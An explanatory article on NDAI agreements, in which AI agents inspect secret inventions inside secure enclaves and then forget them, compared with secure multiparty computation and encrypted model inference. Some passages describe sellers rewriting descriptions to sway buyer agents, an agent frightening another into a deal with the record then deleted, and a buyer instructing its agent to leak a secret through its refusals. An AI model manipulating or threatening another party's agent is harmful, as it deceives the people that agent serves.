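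With a seller's share of 0.6, as in the worked example, the buyer's average payoff stays positive up to an error size of 0.4 without a cap and 0.6 with one. The average idea is worth only 0.5, so these are large errors. The assumptions lead to the following formulas for the buyer's average payoff, the second of which holds for a cap of θ and errors no larger than θ:

- without a cap: (1 − θ − E)/4
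- with a cap: (1 − θ − E)/4 + E²/(12θ)

| Error size E | Buyer's average payoff, no cap | Buyer's average payoff, with cap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors at all | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Just above zero | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | 0 |

The drop between the first two rows is a serious problem. However small the errors are, half of them are negative, and every negative error prevents a sale. An agent that is never wrong by more than a cent would still lose half of all sales and half of the gains from trade. Stephenson and colleagues claim in their abstract that the two safeguards preserve "most of the efficiency gains", but their appendix does not support this. It does support the weaker claim that both sides do better on average with the enclave than without it, as long as errors stay below the limit.

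The problem is mainly the acceptance rule. In the worked example, the seller's agent would reject 0.47 because the right price is 0.48, and the seller would get only 0.16. A more flexible agent could accept anything comfortably above 0.16, but the buyer's agent would then have a reason to offer less.

The buyer could also add a small buffer to every offer. Stephenson and colleagues examine this for very large errors, up to 2θ in either direction, and find that a small buffer helps only if the seller's share is below one half. In their model that share is θ = (1 + α₀)/2, which is never below one half. A buffer works better when errors are small. If the agent is never off by more than 0.05, adding 0.05 to each offer saves every deal and raises the buyer's average payoff from about 0.09 to about 0.15.

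In the appendix, a capped buyer can tolerate errors of size 12/11, more than the most valuable possible idea is worth, when θ is 6/11. That value of θ corresponds to a seller who could realise only one eleventh of the idea's value on their own. A seller with better alternatives gets a larger share, so the buyer can tolerate only smaller errors.

This analysis assumes that errors are random. Stephenson and colleagues point out that a buyer can correct a consistent bias by telling the agent to pay a little less. They also acknowledge that errors may grow with an invention's complexity, which could reduce the gains substantially. A seller might also word the description so that the buyer's agent overvalues the idea, and averaging does not help against errors the seller causes deliberately.

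### Setting a budget for an unknown idea

The buyer sets the budget in step 3, before anyone on its side has seen the idea. But the main text gives the budget as P̄ = min{ω, Φ}, which the buyer could calculate only if it already knew ω.

The theorem still holds if the budget cap is corrected to θ, because no idea is worth more than 1 and so no correct price exceeds θ. The appendix on errors uses this cap. But it protects the buyer less than a cap of ω, which would never let the buyer pay more than the idea was worth. With a cap of 0.6, an agent that misjudges an idea worth 0.1 could pay 0.6 for it, which is why the buyer can lose money. The agent could set a tighter limit after reading the idea, but that limit would depend on the same faulty valuation.

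In practice, nobody knows the greatest value an invention might have. A low budget will exclude some of the best ideas, but raising it puts more money at risk if an agent makes a mistake.

A buyer might also set a low budget on purpose. In the worked example, a seller who accepted 0.20 for the whole idea would still do better than the fallback of 0.16, and the buyer would gain 0.60. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller can offer less of the idea. For a part worth one third, 0.20 is the normal price. The seller would then end up with about 0.29 in total and the buyer with 0.13, less than the 0.32 the buyer would have earned with an adequate budget. This works only if the seller can divide the idea, so the owner of an indivisible recipe would have to choose between 0.20 and 0.16.

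### Can an agent value an idea by reading it?

In the model, the buyer's agent knows what the idea is worth after reading it. This is the most demanding assumption, and it appears mostly in a footnote, where Stephenson and colleagues say their result depends on agents being able to assess an invention's performance accurately enough.

An agent could check whether the hardening recipe was consistent with known metallurgy, run simulations and look for gaps in the test data. It could not harden a blade itself, so it would have to rely on the engineer's test data. The value of the method would also depend on the investor's factories and on what competitors were about to do. Stephenson and colleagues rightly argue that a seller's agent cannot disclose more value than the idea contains, but a seller can easily exaggerate that value.

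Software flaws are much easier to judge, because a program can run the attack against a copy of the software and check whether it works. Tramèr and colleagues built a scheme on this in *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (2017), eight years before the NDAI paper. The person who has found a flaw runs an enclave that tests the attack and signs a statement that it succeeded, so the buyer learns that the attack works without learning how.

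The name refers to an enclave where the computer's owner can see everything inside, as through glass, but cannot change what happens there. Such an enclave is still useful because only the seller can see inside, and the seller already knows the secret. Tramèr and colleagues built a marketplace for software flaws that connected such an enclave to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, by Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), calls this hardware a transparent enclave and shows that it can support zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

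An NDAI agreement needs more from the hardware, because the enclave holds secrets from both sides. If the engineer hosted a leaky enclave, the hardening method would be safe, but the engineer could read the investor's budget and the private instructions to the investor's agent. If the investor hosted it, the investor could read the method.

Datasets are another favourable case. In *PraaS*, Akkus, Rimac and Chen describe a Nokia Bell Labs system that uses ordinary code, not AI, to check a confidential dataset inside an enclave and give possible buyers a signed result. A check on health records might confirm that every age is below 100 and that each body mass index fits the recorded height and weight. The signed result includes a hash of the dataset, so a buyer can later confirm that they received the same data that passed the check. Drawing a random sample from five million entries took 267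 seconds on a kind of machine that Akkus and colleagues say can cost as little as €0.09 an hour.

Both sides can read the checking code beforehand. The seller has to make sure the code does not copy private data into the result, and that a buyer cannot piece the data together from the results of many different checks. Akkus and colleagues suggest refusing suspicious checks or limiting their number.

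Such a system is cheap and predictable, but the buyer has to know what to ask. An AI agent that reads the whole dataset could notice a defect nobody had thought to check for, which is one reason Stephenson and colleagues prefer full disclosure inside an enclave to proofs about selected properties. Neither method shows that the records describe real patients.

### Exchanging the idea for the money

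Step 5 requires the idea and the payment to change hands together. But whoever controls the host can block messages, so an investor who controlled it could take the method and block the payment, and an engineer who controlled it could do the reverse.

Cryptographers call an exchange fair if either both parties get what they are due or neither does. Pass and colleagues proved that secure processors without trusted clocks cannot guarantee fairness for every kind of two-party computation. Secure processors with trusted clocks can, if each party has one. A single processor is enough for some tasks, such as a fair coin toss, but not in general. A single enclave in a data centre therefore cannot guarantee a fair exchange by itself.

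Stephenson and colleagues propose a smart contract that releases the invention and the payment automatically. The contract can handle the payment: the investor deposits the budget before the session, and the contract pays the engineer when it receives a signed agreement from the enclave. Delivering the method is harder, because a public blockchain cannot hold a secret in readable form, and the key to an encrypted copy still has to pass through the host, which could block it. A neutral host would have less reason to interfere. Stephenson and colleagues also propose dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers to make theft harder. If any three of five enclaves could release the secret, one uncooperative host could not block delivery.

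Schlegel and Sun encountered the same difficulty in their more general theory of agents that can commit to forgetting. In their example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and keeps the seller in custody while it checks the list. If the list is good, the seller keeps the money and leaves. If not, the KGB takes a fictional pill that erases the names from memory, gets its money back, and releases the seller. Forgetting removes the buyer's temptation to reject the list and use it anyway, but the scheme still needs someone to hold the money.

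The KGB has an advantage over an agent in an enclave because it can check the names against its own files and follow up on them. The agent can consult only what its principal loaded beforehand, unless it has an outside connection, which could also leak the secret.

### Attempts to build it

Since 2025, several groups have built parts of this mechanism, mostly as prototypes. *DealProof* describes a system in which a buyer's and a seller's agent negotiate over a private dataset inside an Intel enclave. When they agree, the hardware signs a record of the terms. *DealProof* says this record also proves that the data were what the seller claimed, but attestation can show only that the data passed a particular check. The agents use Anthropic's Claude, whose weights are not public, so the enclave presumably holds only the program that directs the agents, while Claude processes the negotiation on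 servers elsewhere.

Molt Negotiation won a developers' contest in 2026. According to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, it keeps each agent's strategy sealed in an enclave, passes only offers between the agents, and settles the deal through a blockchain escrow. This would suit the plaintiff and the defendant who want to hide their limits, but it does not let a buyer inspect an invention.

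The market for software flaws has also attracted new work. At a June 2025 camp run by the academic blockchain initiative IC3, a team built DeadDrop. IC3 (2025) describes it as a private channel between people who find flaws in smart contracts and the developers responsible for them. DeadDrop uses enclaves and a cryptographic method for collecting messages without revealing who is collecting them. This helps the two sides make contact before they bargain.

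*awesome ndai*, a public list of resources for developers, includes tutorials, test environments and related papers, but no market in which inventors sell ideas this way. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) reports an early trial in which AI players in the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules than when they could not.

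## What changes when a buyer's agent can inspect information and forget it?

Arrow's buyer has no reason to pay for an idea after reading it, because he keeps it either way. If buyers could bind themselves to forget whatever they didn't buy, sellers could safely let them read everything. On this view, the disclosure paradox arises because buyers can't commit to forgetting, and the NDAI agreement is one way to make that commitment.

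Suppose the investor has to choose between two furnaces, A and B. The right one will earn $10 million and the wrong one will earn nothing. The investor can only guess which is right, but the engineer knows and wants $3 million for the answer.

| After reading the answer, the investor | Investor remembers it | Investor forgets it unless they buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $7m | $7m |
| Refuses | $10m | $5m on average |

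An investor who will remember what the engineer discloses does $3 million better by refusing to pay, so the engineer keeps quiet. If the investor will forget the information unless they buy it, they do $2 million better by paying. The investor has to commit to forgetting before reading, because anyone who already knew the information would rather keep it for free than forget it.

### From drugs to language models

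People cannot choose to forget, but some sedatives stop new long-term memories from forming for up to an hour. *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* (johnswentworth, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly proposed using such drugs in psychological tests. In a comment, johnswentworth added that a negotiator could take the drug, hear the other side's secret, and record a message telling their later self whether to accept the deal. johnswentworth doubted that this had much immediate practical value, but Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a researcher at the University of Warwick, replied that the value was extremely high because the idea "solves IP rights entirely".

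Other readers raised problems with the drugs. The drug doctors most often use for this purpose leaves people too groggy to judge a deal well. Some kinds of memory may also survive, because people whose brain damage prevents them from remembering new events can still improve at a skill with practice.

A stateless language model can apply its full abilities to reading the secret and keep none of it afterwards. Whether anyone can prove the deletion depends on the hardware.

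### The Information Bazaar

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment on this idea, run in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues presented the work at a conference in October 2024, in *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*.

The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Each passage belonged to the institutions of the paper's first and last authors, and its price depended on how often other researchers cited the first author. The model Llama 2 70B wrote questions that particular passages could answer, and the team kept the best 110.

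A buyer's agent posts a tender, which contains its question and the most it may spend. Sellers' agents search their stock and reply with quotes, each containing a price, a relevance score and the passage itself. The buyer's side narrows the quotes to 50 by score, a small ranking model picks the best three, and a language model reads those three and decides which to buy. The simulator then erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent can use what it bought to ask follow-up questions before it writes an answer for its principal.

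The tender would be a weak point in a confidential market because every seller sees the buyer's question and budget. For example, an investor who asked how to harden turbine blades would reveal a plan to make harder blades.

Rahaman and colleagues measured the effect of inspection with 30 questions. For each question, they offered the models three passages, the one the question was based on and two related ones. The models either read the passages in full or saw only the titles of the papers and sections. The table shows how their purchases changed when they could read the passages.

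| What the model bought | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right passage | +4.79% | +17.24% | +18.34% |
| Right passage and others | +3.83% | +1.38% | −13.06% |
| Only other passages | −3.45% | −14.75% | −6.65% |
| Nothing | −6.71% | −6.90% | +3.63% |

All three models bought the right passage alone more often, but for different reasons. GPT-4 mostly stopped buying the wrong passages, while Llama 2 mostly stopped buying unnecessary passages along with the right one. The directions of these changes are more reliable than their exact sizes, because each model's column would add up to zero if the figures were percentage points, and none does.

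Inspection also led to better final answers. The agent used Llama 2 and had budgets of $10 to $200 in a market where a typical passage cost about $10, and GPT-4 judged the results. Answers stopped improving after about $50 of spending without inspection, but kept improving with it. However, the agents that could not inspect passages also lacked the ranking model, so some of the improvement may have come from better search rather than the language model's judgement.

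The buyers made some odd mistakes. When Rahaman and colleagues offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. It improved when the prompt told it to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who guarded the budget. Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. Order also affected the choice among three passages, with Llama 2 favouring the last, GPT-3.5 avoiding the first, and GPT-4 slightly biased against the last.

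The results support the claim that a model which reads information before buying it chooses better than one which sees only the label. The experiment did not test whether forgetting can be made secure. The simulator erased the information, and the papers were already public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. The sellers also had fixed prices and no opportunity to lie.

### Newer buyers

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are long obsolete, and current models read technical text far better, but order bias persisted in later models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them choose among eight household products displayed in two rows. All three favoured the top row. The study estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The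 ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference.

Sellers could also exploit the buyers. When an AI agent rewrote a product's description once, its market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping. These models also have newer successors, and products on a shopping page are not secrets, but an engineer's agent could rewrite a description of the hardening method in the same way.

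Other recent simulations give buyers less to inspect than the Bazaar did. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents choose software tools from seller-written descriptions of at most 300 characters. The experiment shuffles the tools for each question so that order bias doesn't consistently favour one seller, though it can still affect individual choices. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) has buyers choose from the top 20 search results, on the grounds that reviewing all the data in a real market would be impractical.

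### A theory of forgetting

Schlegel and Sun describe forgetting in terms of game theory, which normally assumes that players have perfect recall. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. Let R(h) be the player's record of a history h, meaning the information sets the player has passed through and the moves they have made. Perfect recall requires that R(h) = R(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same information set, so two situations can look the same to a player only if the player's record is the same in both. An investor who has read "A" has a different record from one who has read "B", so under perfect recall the investor can never go back to not knowing which it was.

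The theory adds a device called X, which Schlegel and Sun present as a fictional pill that a player may take before making a move. X makes the player's information sets coarser, meaning the player can no longer tell apart some situations that they could before. After taking X, the investor could no longer tell whether the answer was A or B.

X does not change anyone's payoffs, and it works only once. A player who takes X cannot later recover what it removed, but remembers taking it. The other players see the player take it, since forgetting in secret would not reassure them. In an enclave, attestation would let the other parties verify that the agent had forgotten.

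Their solution to Arrow's paradox uses a game much like the furnace choice, but with four possible states of the world. The buyer should choose A in state 1 and B in state 2. In states 3 and 4 the choice doesn't matter to the buyer, but a third party would pay to know which of the two states holds. With X, a buyer who refuses to buy the information forgets the state, and trade becomes an equilibrium for suitable payoffs. If the buyer refuses in state 3 or 4, the seller can still sell the information to the third party.

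### Other deals that forgetting makes possible

Some secrets are safe to share for one purpose but not for others. Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries on the brink of war, each unsure how strong the other is. Each could send a general to inspect the other's weapons, negotiate a settlement based on what both generals saw, and have the generals forget the details. Neither side could then use the visit to plan an attack. The terms of the settlement would still show roughly who was stronger, but not where the weapons were.

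Forgetting can also weaken a reputation for stubbornness. A customer would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that the vendor values at $2,000. The vendor asks $10,000 and the customer offers $4,000. Each suspects that the other might never give in, so both pretend to be that stubborn and wait. In the standard equilibrium, the probability that a bargainer who is only pretending has given in by time t is 1 − e^(−βt/3), where β measures how much the bargainers lose by waiting. The wait can last until T = −3 log(π)/β, where π is the initial probability that the other side is truly stubborn.

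Waiting destroys most of the gain. An ordinary bargainer is willing to give in at the start for $2,000, so waiting cannot be worth more than that on average. Each side therefore expects $2,000 from a sale that could create $10,000.

If only the customer can take X, the customer keeps forgetting how long the bargaining has lasted and keeps offering $4,000. The vendor sees that waiting will not wear the customer down, and gives in. The customer gets $8,000 and the vendor still gets $2,000, so all of the improvement goes to the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun do not work out the case where both sides can forget, but two bargainers who cannot be worn down might never agree.

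Some threats stop working only if a whole group forgets. Suppose a gang kills shopkeepers who offer too little protection money, to make later victims pay more. A single shopkeeper who forgot the murders would gain nothing, because the gang would still want to frighten the others. If all the shopkeepers forgot together and the gang saw them do it, killing would no longer build a reputation.

A seller can benefit from forgetting its customers. Schlegel and Sun adapt an example by Wei Dai in which a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

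If the pharmacist remembers who bought on the first day, a first-day purchase reveals that the customer can afford a higher price. Customers anticipate this, and some hold back. The pharmacist charges $30 on the first day, and only customers who value the product at $60 or more buy it. The next day, the pharmacist charges those customers $60 and everyone else $30. Average revenue per customer over the two days is 0.4 × ($30 + $60) + 0.3 × $30 = $45.

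A pharmacist who forgets charges $50 each day. Half of customers buy on both days, so average revenue per customer is 0.5 × $100 = $50. The pharmacist gains $5, but the customer's average benefit falls from $32.50 to $25. Credible forgetting helps the pharmacist here but reduces their combined benefit.

### When the inspector needs advice

An agent that reads an offer in full can still misjudge it, because the seller decides what the offer includes. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example from forecasting. A buyer believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows one fact that would raise the estimate to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. Under the paper's formula for the value of information, using a standard logarithmic scoring rule, the first fact alone appears to be worth 0.31,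 and the two together only 0.04. A seller whose pay depends on apparent value will leave out the second fact. Similarly, the engineer could show a test in which treated blades lasted twice as long, but not mention that the test ran at a low temperature.

The recursive inspection protocol lets the inspecting agent go back to the market for advice. For example, another seller might offer, for a small fee, the fact that the treated blades fail when hot. Another agent reads that offer and decides whether to buy it. That agent can seek advice in the same way, down to a depth fixed in advance. The deepest agent decides first and can see all the offers. Each later agent sees the advice already bought and the offers still to be judged. The principal's final decision uses only information that the agents have paid for.

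A buyer's agent can choose badly if it forgets purchased advice before making its final decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh considered a simpler design in which each piece of advice informs only the next decision. For example, a diner is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and an adviser adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the diner forgets the advice after using it to evaluate the seller's offer, they know only that legumes are toxic and eat rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier.

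The paper proves that a perfectly rational buyer, before knowing what the market will offer, expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that follows the same payment rules. Language models are not perfectly rational, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no tests of models using the working server they built. Each round of advice also costs money and takes time. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that shopping agents pay small sums for verified product data, and it identifies deciding what to buy next and when to stop as the central open problem.

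Advice also creates a confidentiality problem, because an adviser has to learn something about the engineer's test to comment on it. The advisers' agents would therefore also have to work inside the enclave and forget what they learned there.

### What "do not buy" gives away

The buyer still learns the agent's decision after the agent forgets the information. In Schlegel and Sun's four-state game, the buyer can infer from an honest refusal that the choice between A and B makes no difference. This harms the seller little, because the buyer still does not know whether the state is 3 or 4.

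The furnace example is less safe. The investor could privately instruct the agent to buy if the answer is B and refuse if it is A. The investor would then always learn the right answer but pay only half the time, for an average gain of $8.5 million instead of $7 million. Forgetting does not prevent this, because the investor can infer the answer from the refusal. The engineer could insist on approving the agent's instructions, but partisan agents are useful partly because their instructions are private. The engineer could also charge a fee for the inspection, but then the investor would be paying before knowing what the information was worth.

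A hardening recipe is much safer, because a single yes or no cannot convey a page of temperatures and timings. An agent that forgets therefore protects long, complex secrets better than short answers. But an investor who knows roughly what the engineer was trying can learn from a refusal that the approach was disappointing, and these hints can accumulate over many sessions.

*Bits Of Secrets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers people who share secrets inside a sealed box that returns a one-bit conclusion. It recommends running the box for a standard length of time, so that the duration reveals nothing more. It also warns that someone inside could threaten to hurt an associate who did not return the desired answer, and suggests including an independent judge who can declare the result void. Forgetting makes such threats more dangerous. If the engineer's agent frightened the investor's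 agent into buying and the enclave then deleted the conversation, the investor would never learn of the threat.

### What the party that forgets can lose

For someone making a decision alone, forgetting useful information can only hurt. Rahaman and colleagues tried to prove that inspection never makes a buyer worse off, but they assumed that reading a passage can never make it less attractive, which is plainly false for a bad passage. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh corrected the result. If U(x) is the payoff from choosing x and I is a piece of free information, then

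E[max over x of E(U(x) | I)] ≥ max over x of E[U(x)].

The left side is the payoff a rational person expects when choosing after seeing I, and the right side is the payoff they expect when choosing without it. Information cannot lower the expected payoff because the person can always ignore it. In the furnace example, the left side is $10 million and the right side is $5 million.

Forgetting therefore benefits the party that forgets only when it changes what other people do, as when the engineer discloses the answer, the carpet vendor gives in, or the pharmacist's customer stops holding back. If other people would have acted the same way anyway, the party gains nothing by forgetting and may lose something.

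A rejected idea can be worth remembering. If the agent finds that the hardening method is a dead end and then forgets why, the investor may spend $2 million on research that leads to the same dead end. The investor also cannot check whether the agent refused for a good reason, because no record of what it read remains. And if the engineer submits the same method again next month, the agent has to evaluate it all over again. Keeping a hash of every rejected document would let the agent recognize exact copies, but it would miss a copy with even one character changed.

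Schlegel and Sun suggest that jurors could use the technology to forget inadmissible evidence, but warn that it could also create bias by withholding relevant information. For example, an agent might discover that the treated blades were dangerous, decline to buy, and leave the investor unaware of a danger in blades already on the market. The parties could agree beforehand on a short list of reasons the agent may give for refusing, including a safety warning, but the investor would learn more about the engineer's method with every reason they added.

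## How does it compare with secure multiparty computation?

An agent has to read both parties' secrets before it can forget them, so the enclave must hold them in readable form during the session. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this exposure because no machine ever holds both inputs, but it is slow for language models. MPC can compare two fortunes in about a millisecond, but running even a fairly small language model under it takes tens of seconds or more per token (a word or part of a word).

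### How MPC works

Andrew Yao introduced secure multiparty computation in 1982 with the millionaires' problem. Many later protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces so that the number can be recovered only by combining enough of them.

Suppose Alice wants to split the number 7 between two computers that keep only the last two digits of every sum. She gives the first computer a random number, 52, and the second 55, because 52 + 55 = 107, which ends in 07. Bob splits 30 into 11 and 19. Each computer adds its own pieces, getting 63 and 74. Those add up to 137, so the answer is 37, and neither computer has received the 7 or the 30. Multiplication takes more work because the computers have to exchange messages.

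*N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of secret sharing by the cryptographer Adi Shamir that works for any number of parties. The scheme hides the secret in a random polynomial of degree t − 1 and gives each party one point on the curve. Any t points determine the polynomial, while fewer reveal nothing about the secret.

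Two parties can also use a garbled circuit. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age ranges they both target. Each company lists five digits, one per age range, with 1 for a range it targets and 0 for a range it doesn't. Suppose the first company targets the two youngest groups, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the second company's vector is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The circuit compares each pair of digits with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both digits are 1. That gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and further gates add the digits to get 1. An efficient circuit needs eight AND gates, five to compare and three to add.

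The companies evaluate the circuit as follows.

1. The first company picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1.
2. For each AND gate, it prepares four encrypted entries, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry holds the key for the right output, and only the two matching input keys can open it. The company shuffles the entries.
3. It sends the second company these tables and the keys for its own five digits. The keys look random, so the second company can't tell which ones mean 1.
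4. The second company gets the keys for its own digits by oblivious transfer. This protocol lets it take one key from each pair without seeing the other key and without the first company learning which one it took.
5. The second company can now open exactly one entry in each table. The entry contains a key for the next gate, and so on to the end.
6. The first company tells it how to decode the final keys, and the second company reads the answer, 1.

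Shumailov and colleagues also describe using a model for this task, which would receive both lists and could output any decimal number. A decimal number can carry much more information than the circuit's output, which can only be a whole number from 0 to 5. If the companies used a model, they should therefore restrict it to the same six answers.

### What the security proof guarantees

Cryptographers call a protocol private if each party could have made up everything it received, knowing only its own input and output. Let xₙ be party n's input, yₙ its output, and viewₙ all the messages it receives. As Heilmann and colleagues explain, there must be an efficient program Sim, the simulator, such that

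Sim(xₙ, yₙ) ≈ viewₙ,

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The second company receives tables and keys that look like random strings. It could have produced equally convincing ones at home from its own vector and the answer 1, so the real ones tell it nothing more about the first company's customers.

The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and often on how the parties behave. Many protocols assume that everyone is honest but curious, which means they follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages. A malicious first company could instead garble a circuit that outputs the second company's entire vector. Stronger protocols add checks to stop this. Protocols based on secret sharing also assume that not too many parties pool their shares.

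These checks are practical for ordinary calculations. In Cerezo Sánchez's tests, an auction with 567,829 AND gates took 1.4 seconds with honest-but-curious parties and 2.6 seconds with protection against malicious ones.

### Two separate choices

Comparisons between AI mediators and cryptography often combine two questions: whether mathematics or hardware keeps the inputs secret, and whether the program follows an exact rule or relies on a model's judgement. Either form of protection can be used with either kind of program.

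| | Exact rule | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics protects the inputs** | Garbled circuit that counts shared age ranges | Language model running on encrypted text |
| **Hardware protects the inputs** | Enclave that checks every age in a dataset is below 100 | Trusted Capable Model Environment or NDAI agreement |

A company that distrusts enclaves could therefore still run a language model under encryption, if it could afford to, and someone who distrusts language models could still run ordinary code in an enclave.

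### The cost of running a model under encryption

A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand AND gates, and a fast system that Cerezo Sánchez cites handled 7 billion AND gates a second. At that rate, one token would take about 17 minutes.

Specialised protocols multiply more efficiently, but other steps then become the bottleneck. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under cryptography in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They explain that multiplication accounts for most of the work in normal computing, whereas cryptography makes steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, far more demanding.

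Most developers therefore replace these steps with approximations. Of the 62 systems, 40 approximated the original model, 14 modified it, and only 7 ran it exactly. The encrypted model may then give a different answer from the model the parties tested.

*From Models to Services* (2026) credits a system called PUMA with the first test on a model of 7 billion parameters. PUMA splits the data among three computers and needs about five minutes per token. Das and colleagues report 164 seconds because they exclude the time for reading the prompt. They also estimate what four such systems would need for a model ten times as large.

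| System | Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Estimate for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two computers using keys prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds |
| PUMA | Data split among three computers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | MPC combined with homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

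These figures give only a rough ranking, since Das and colleagues could directly compare only one pair among 1,891. SIGMA's times exclude preparing its keys, which take up 255 to 419 gigabytes per query. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys would reach about 1.4 terabytes and take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports cutting SIGMA's running time by about a quarter on BERT-large, a much smaller model.

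Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. An encrypted value can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the server has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that keeps everything encrypted while the model writes an answer, so the customer can go offline in the meantime. Even after optimisation, GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, needed 1,072 bootstraps and 544 seconds per token.

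Other recent systems are faster. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) produces a token from Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in under 100 seconds on a GPU by storing encrypted intermediate results and reusing them for later tokens. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running all 32 layers of the same model on a single GPU. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported reading an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 94.5 seconds on one GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type.

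A mediator that answers only yes or no benefits from this progress because it needs to produce only one token. At the speeds You and colleagues achieved, an encrypted verdict on a short paragraph should take at most a couple of minutes. But the engineer's test data might run to fifty pages, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not understand the data well enough. Stronger models often write out their reasoning before answering. At 100 seconds per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 28 hours.

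Most of these systems also assume one customer with one secret. If the engineer and the investor encrypted their secrets with the same key, whoever held it could read both, so they would have to split the key between them. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol. Without further checks, a server could run a different model unnoticed, whereas attestation lets the parties check which model an enclave is running.

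A GPU enclave adds far less overhead than secure multiparty computation. Schlegel and Sun put its slowdown at under 7%. The GPU is essential to that result. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports tests in which small models ran about 14 times slower in an enclave on a main processor than on an unprotected GPU. Nearly all of the difference came from the processor, which was 13 times slower than the GPU even without the enclave.

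Das and colleagues estimate that cryptography slows a 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A job that takes one minute in a GPU enclave would take between 17 hours and 70 days. Faster chips will help, but the size of the largest model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. This excludes designs that use only part of the model for each token. FLUTE reached 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the computation.

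### Testing the TCME comparison

Shumailov and colleagues compare their Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME) with MPC and with zero-knowledge proofs. In shortened form, their comparison runs as follows.

| | TCME | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Loosely defined tasks on private data | Joint calculation on private data | Convincing others without revealing the input |
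| What users must trust | The model's ability and trustworthiness | Mathematical assumptions, limits on collusion, or both | The soundness and secrecy of the proof |
| Communication | Grows with the input, in one round | Can grow more slowly than the input, in a fixed number of rounds | Can stay constant, with no interaction |
| Computation | Running the model | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit |

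The row on trust leaves out the hardware, which a TCME inside an enclave also depends on. The row on communication makes MPC look better than it is for tasks that need a language model. Sending a long report to an enclave takes a few megabytes at most, while PUMA's three computers exchange 2.1 gigabytes for every token.

In the row on computation, the model and the circuit do different jobs. A model uses about the same amount of computation for easy and hard questions of the same length, but it is more likely to get the hard ones wrong. Secure multiparty computation needs a larger circuit for a more complex task, but the circuit always computes the agreed function.

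Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this. In graph colouring, someone colours the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a person knows a valid colouring without revealing it. A TCME would instead have a model check the colouring and report whether it is valid. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, checked colourings of a thousand random networks with 5 to 25 points and was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid, but it accepted only 14% of all the valid colourings.

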